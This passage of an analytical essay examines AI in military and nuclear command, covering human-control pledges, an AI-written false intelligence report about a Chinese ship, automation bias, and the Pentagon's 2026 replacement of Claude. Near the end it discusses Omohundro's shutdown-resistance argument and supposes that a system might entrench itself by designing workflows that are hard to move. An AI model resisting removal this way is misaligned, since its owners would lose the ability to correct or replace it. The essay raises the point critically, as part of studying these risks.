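The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* would have done nothing on any of the three dates, because no nuclear weapon exploded. The same is true of Kahn's version and of Perimeter, even if someone had switched Perimeter on and removed its officers. Waiting for nuclear explosions is a crude safeguard, but it would have kept all three systems from responding to these faults.

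A computer that fired as soon as the warning system reported an attack would probably have fired all three times. Colossus has this kind of authority, and so would the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States. The designers of such a computer could require a second source to agree before it fired. That rule would have stopped it from firing in 1979 and 1980 if it had read the satellites and radars directly. If it had read only the processed reports that reached the commanders' screens, both sources could have contained the same error.

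In 1983, checking a warning against a second source took longer, because ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after launch. A computer that waited for the radar data would not have fired, but it would have used up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

So engineers could have written much of what the officers did into a program, but Petrov's judgement that five missiles made no sense as an attack is harder to automate. A rule to ignore any attack of five missiles or fewer would have given the right answer that night, but an enemy could exploit it, just as it could exploit the five-bomb setting on Kahn's machine. Petrov could treat such a small attack as suspicious without committing himself to ignore the next one.

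The comparison is biased in people's favor because it uses alarms that they handled well, and a serious mistake might have left no one alive to record it. Three successes do not establish that people would handle the next hundred alarms correctly.

### What governments have promised

At a meeting in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a statement of intent that didn't define control or provide for inspections, and it covered only two of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons.

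American law also requires a "human in the loop" only loosely. The defence act for the 2025 financial year made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty. A 2023 bill that would have banned spending on launches without meaningful human control did not pass. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further than the act, promising to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. But a later president can change that policy without asking Congress.

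Congress has since considered rules for weapons in general. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the panel's approval does not make them law.

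The most recent promise is the vaguest. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

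No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying only that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and does not mention military or nuclear decisions. Bessent's wording also varies between "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target, and "major" operations, which might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

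The two governments had agreed on more practical measures in September. After an earlier summit in Washington, they announced a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Such a channel might help a general find out that a machine has made a mistake, as the officers in *WarGames* needed to, but it cannot prevent the mistake.

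All these promises concern the final decision to use force, but AI can affect what the person making it believes long before then. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, draws on government documents and contracts to argue that the United States is adding AI to the systems that predict a nuclear launch. The article warns especially about "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. A president who ordered such an attack because a computer predicted a launch would be in full control of the decision, but could still start a nuclear war over a launch that nobody had planned.

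### The Chinese ship

A smaller version of this problem had already occurred in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, when a US intelligence report made using AI falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

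An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes the CNN report, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

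The armed forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report shortly before the operation and discovered how the analyst had produced it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits an analyst at the command with the discovery, apparently through a misreading. The article adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

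CNN's sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon declined to comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a grave provocation, though it might have ended in an apology. CNN's account does not involve nuclear forces or a computer that could fire weapons.

### When people follow the machine

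Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency that led pilots to believe a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. People with this bias also overlook problems the system has not flagged. They keep the formal authority to disagree but rarely use it.

That description probably fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. It fits the commanders less well. The report they received looked like ordinary intelligence, and they apparently did not know until the last moment that a chatbot had written it. They trusted a colleague, as they have to every day. The second use of AI therefore caused much of the harm, because it removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious.

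Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always hidden their uncertainty and failed to ask where their information came from. AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the evidence. Recent experiments support her. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people relying on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, behaviour the researchers called "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

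A Defense One article (2026) warns that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that helps them spot rare exceptions. Petrov later described relying on a similar feeling when he made his own decision.

Better software does not necessarily solve this. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool makes mistakes in 50 of every 1,000 reports, and wary analysts catch 90% of them, so five false reports get through. A new version makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, but the analysts have come to trust it and catch just 10% of them, so nine get through. A sufficiently accurate tool would still let fewer false reports through, but a commander cannot judge how safe a tool is from its error rate alone.

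Lack of time has a similar effect. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Keating also describes an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was one of about 1,000 targets hit on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of an AI command system called Maven. Outdated data was the likely cause, so automation bias may not have been involved. But the number of officers who approved the targets and the hours they worked are not public, and even a hundred officers working ten hours each would have had only an hour per target.

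In 1979 and 1980, officers could reject the warnings because satellites and radars gave them information that was independent of the faulty computers. The officials who stopped the boarding also checked the evidence behind the finished report. That kind of check becomes harder when one program has already merged the intercepts, the public records and the manifest into a single answer. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such safeguards could include labeling any report that AI helped to write, and giving the person who approves an attack the original evidence and enough time to read it.

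## Which is harder to undo, a commitment or a dependence?

An officer with the original evidence and enough time can overrule a computer's report. Removing the computer is a bigger step, and how hard that is depends on whether its builders ruled out removing it (entrenchment by commitment) or people came to rely on it (entrenchment by dependence).

A commitment is generally harder to undo than a dependence, though a dependence is harder to avoid. The table compares the two, using the doomsday machine and the courier firm's routing software as examples.

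| | Commitment (the doomsday machine) | Dependence (the routing software) |
|---|---|---|
| When the lock-in happens | The day the owners switch the machine on | Over several years, on no particular day |
| Who wants it | The owners, so that an enemy believes their threat | Often nobody, though the supplier may welcome it |
| What removal costs | The full punishment, from the first day | Little at first, then more each year |
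| Who pays | The owners, their enemies and bystanders, all at once | Mostly the staff and customers who use the system |
| Who is able to remove it | Nobody, unless the builders left a way in | The owner, with the help of the people who rely on it |
| What warning there is | The design, for anyone who may read it | Small signs, such as a manual method that nobody has used for a year |
| What prevents it | Not building the machine, or building a lock that expires | Alternatives that work and that people practise using |

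A commitment is arguably harder to undo than a dependence because trying to undo it can be worse than leaving it in place. If the doomsday machine explodes whenever anyone tries to disarm it, disarming it kills everybody, while leaving it alone only might. So unless the machine is certain to go off anyway, its owners do better to leave it alone, however much they regret building it. A bigger budget or a new government would not help them, though either could help owners who merely depend on a machine.

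This argument holds only if the lock is perfect. Suppose engineers found a way to disarm the machine that had only a 10% chance of setting it off. At the invented rate used earlier, a 0.3% chance each year, the total risk of the machine going off passes 10% after about 35 years. Owners who expected to keep it longer than that should therefore try to disarm it, leaving aside any ordinary wars it might prevent. Real commitments are probably more like this imperfect lock. Somebody wrote the software and can usually rewrite it, and Soviet leaders could cancel Perimeter while they were alive.

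Dependence may also be harder to undo because nobody has to choose it. A government that wants a doomsday machine must pay for it, build it and decide to turn it on, and people can object at every stage. When Kahn described one, he found that everybody objected. Nobody at the courier firm proposed that it should lose the ability to plan its own routes, so nobody had a chance to object. Removing a useful system is also unattractive to the manager who has to order it, because the manager gets blamed for the immediate trouble, while the benefit is preventing an accident.

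### What waiting costs

The cost of removing a useful system can grow to exceed the expected harm of keeping it. Suppose, as an invented example, that removal would cost 1 unit on the first day, and that this cost grows by 30% a year as people forget the old methods and the firm throws out its old equipment. If keeping the system carries an expected harm of 5 units, removal is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 5. The last column shows the same system with an owner who maintains fallbacks, which slows the growth to 10% a year.

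| Years in use | Cost of removal, no fallbacks | Cost of removal, with fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 2.6 |

Without fallbacks, removing the system is worthwhile through year six but no longer in year seven. The change can go unnoticed because the system works as it did before and the off switch is still there.

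The owner also has to know that the expected harm is 5. If the owner believes it is only 2, removal stops looking worthwhile after the second year. An accident in year eight might reveal the true figure, but by then removal would cost 8.2.

With fallbacks, removing the system is worthwhile through year sixteen. But fallbacks cost money every year, and the system may turn out to be harmless. Suppose they cost 0.1 units a year, or 1 unit over ten years, and the owner learns in year ten whether the system is dangerous. If it is, an owner without fallbacks keeps it and bears the harm of 5, because removal would cost 13.8. An owner with fallbacks removes it for 2.6, which saves 2.4. The fallbacks are worth maintaining only if there was at least a 42% chance that the system would prove dangerous.

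The answer changes if the harm is 50. Both owners then remove the system, but the one with fallbacks saves 11.2 by removing it, and the fallbacks are worth having at any chance above 9%. A courier firm might reasonably decide against fallbacks, but an air force that uses a computer to choose targets would have much less excuse for doing so.

The table's figures assume the owner stops at once, but an owner can also end a dependence gradually. An owner who starts in year eight might use 1.5 units to retrain people over two years and another 1.5 to remove the system afterward. If keeping the system during those two years brought an expected harm of 1, the total would be 4, and removal would again be worthwhile. This works only while someone still remembers the old method well enough to teach it, or can work it out again.

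The doomsday machine cannot be phased out gradually. The consequences of removing it are prohibitive from the first day onward, and retraining the staff does not reduce them.

### The attempt to remove Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Anthropic's Claude, an AI system that its armed forces had come to rely on. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each received a $200 million contract in July 2025 to supply the Pentagon, but only Claude ran on its classified networks. One reason, according to a defence official, was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy.

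Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, described how its leaders noticed their dependence on Anthropic's AI, Claude. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its ruler, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused to work in the middle of the next fight, and he was frightened that somebody else might be able to switch it off. Fortune (2026) reported that he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the department was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

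The public dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted the right to any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says that Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept and that it refused the day before.

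On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). PBS reported that the Pentagon had six months to comply because Claude was already embedded in military platforms. Hegseth formally declared the company's products a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove them as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

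The people who used Claude expected replacing it to be slow and painful. In March a contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" (republished in Air Force Times, 2026). Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its targeting and intelligence software. Joe Saunders, whose company sells security software to the government, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

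Some of them also stalled. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to stall too, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

Other problems with replacing Claude were harder to budget for. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that experienced users had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. With a new model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. The Pentagon also did not know how much it relied on Claude. According to Defense One, it was reportedly asking its commands to describe their use.

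The change went faster than many of these people expected. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was eight days after the deadline, but well short of 12 months. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

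Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success, since Michael was responsible for it and Palantir sells Maven. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so this is weak evidence that the replacement models were worse.

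The courts have not forced the Pentagon to take Claude back. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting, but the ruling left the armed forces free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law.

### How far the case can be stretched

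The Pentagon's experience counts against the idea that a useful system soon becomes impossible to remove. Although users disliked the order and some stalled, the work still moved within about six months. But this was an easy case. The order came only about eight months after the contract, and in the invented example, removal at that point would cost about 1.2, barely more than on the first day. Three rival companies were eager to take over, and the customer was rich and could threaten people's careers.

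The Pentagon also replaced Claude with other AI models, so it never tried to do without AI, and its reliance on AI in general may have grown in the meantime. Another official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Staff under such a rule can forget how to work without AI, even if their organisation changes suppliers every year.

As far as anyone has reported, Claude did nothing to stay. All the resistance came from people, who stalled or went to court, and Anthropic could have kept its contract by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The episode therefore doesn't test Omohundro's argument that a capable system would resist being turned off, but it suggests that a system that wanted to stay would find people inclined to help it. Staff were already delaying Claude's removal to finish their workflows, and such a system could have encouraged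 them by designing workflows that were hard to move.

### When usefulness comes first and protection follows

Some fictional computers become entrenched through both commitment and dependence. Skynet gained its position by being useful, then defended it with missiles. Colossus had walls and missiles to protect it from the start, and it planned to make itself useful later.

War can make a useful system hard to remove, even if no one intends it. The armed forces were using Claude in operations against Iran when they were ordered to replace it. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected to need over a month before he could begin moving those operations to another system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). So the armed forces kept using a product their own department had called a security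 risk, because stopping in the middle of a war looked worse.

Rivalry can have the same effect in peacetime. Suppose that in the invented example a hostile neighbour would take advantage of any gap in the state's defences, which makes removal 2 units worse in every year. Removal is then worthwhile only through year four instead of six without fallbacks, and through year eleven instead of sixteen with them. The fallbacks still help, but they do not reduce the 2 units the neighbour adds. If the neighbour added 5 units, removal would never be worthwhile, however well the state had maintained its old methods.

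A state might also turn a dependence into a commitment for sensible reasons. Michael worried that software might fail or refuse to work during a fight. A state with that worry could seal the system against interference, giving it its own power supply, hidden copies and no outside access. That would protect it from enemy saboteurs and from a supplier who changed the terms, but it would also hinder the owners if they later wanted to stop it. Colossus's builders took this approach. Michael chose a safer one. Fortune reported that he told an interviewer he wanted every company's models on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

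### Why the remedies are not interchangeable

A ban on automated launch targets commitment. If governments kept to it, no computer could start a nuclear war on its own, and nobody would have a reason to build a machine that punishes its owners for interfering. Even imperfect compliance would bring some of the benefit, because a state that had to hide such a machine could not use it to frighten anyone.

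The same ban would not have changed the Pentagon's reliance on Claude, which had no authority to launch anything. It also would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship.

Dependence calls for more practical measures, beginning with spare capacity. An organisation needs enough trained people and working equipment to carry on at a reduced level when the system stops, and it can test this by rehearsing a shutdown. Suppose a headquarters turns off its AI tools for one day every three months and gets through 90% of its usual work. If the figure is 70% a year later, its commanders can see a growing dependence that would normally go unnoticed, while retraining is still cheap.

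Using several suppliers guards against the failure or bad behaviour of one, but only if the alternatives are ready. The Pentagon's four contracts were little help in February 2026, because three of the companies had no model on the classified networks. An official admitted to Axios that the others were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The alternatives also need to fail independently. If two systems are each down on 1% of days, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down on one day in 10,000. But if half of each system's failures come from a shared data centre, both will be down on about one day in 200.

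None of this helps with a doomsday machine. A country could have thousands of well-trained missile crews and still be unable to disarm it. Rehearsing a shutdown would set it off, and if the rehearsal did succeed, a watching enemy would learn that the machine had an off switch. A second machine from another supplier would only add another computer that might misfire.

The remedies can work against each other. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare was a small, private ban. It might have restrained a customer with no other suppliers, but the Pentagon had others, and the more it has, the less any one of them can restrain it by refusing. Having several suppliers still protects well against dependence, but it means that limits on automated weapons have to come from laws and treaties that bind the buyer.
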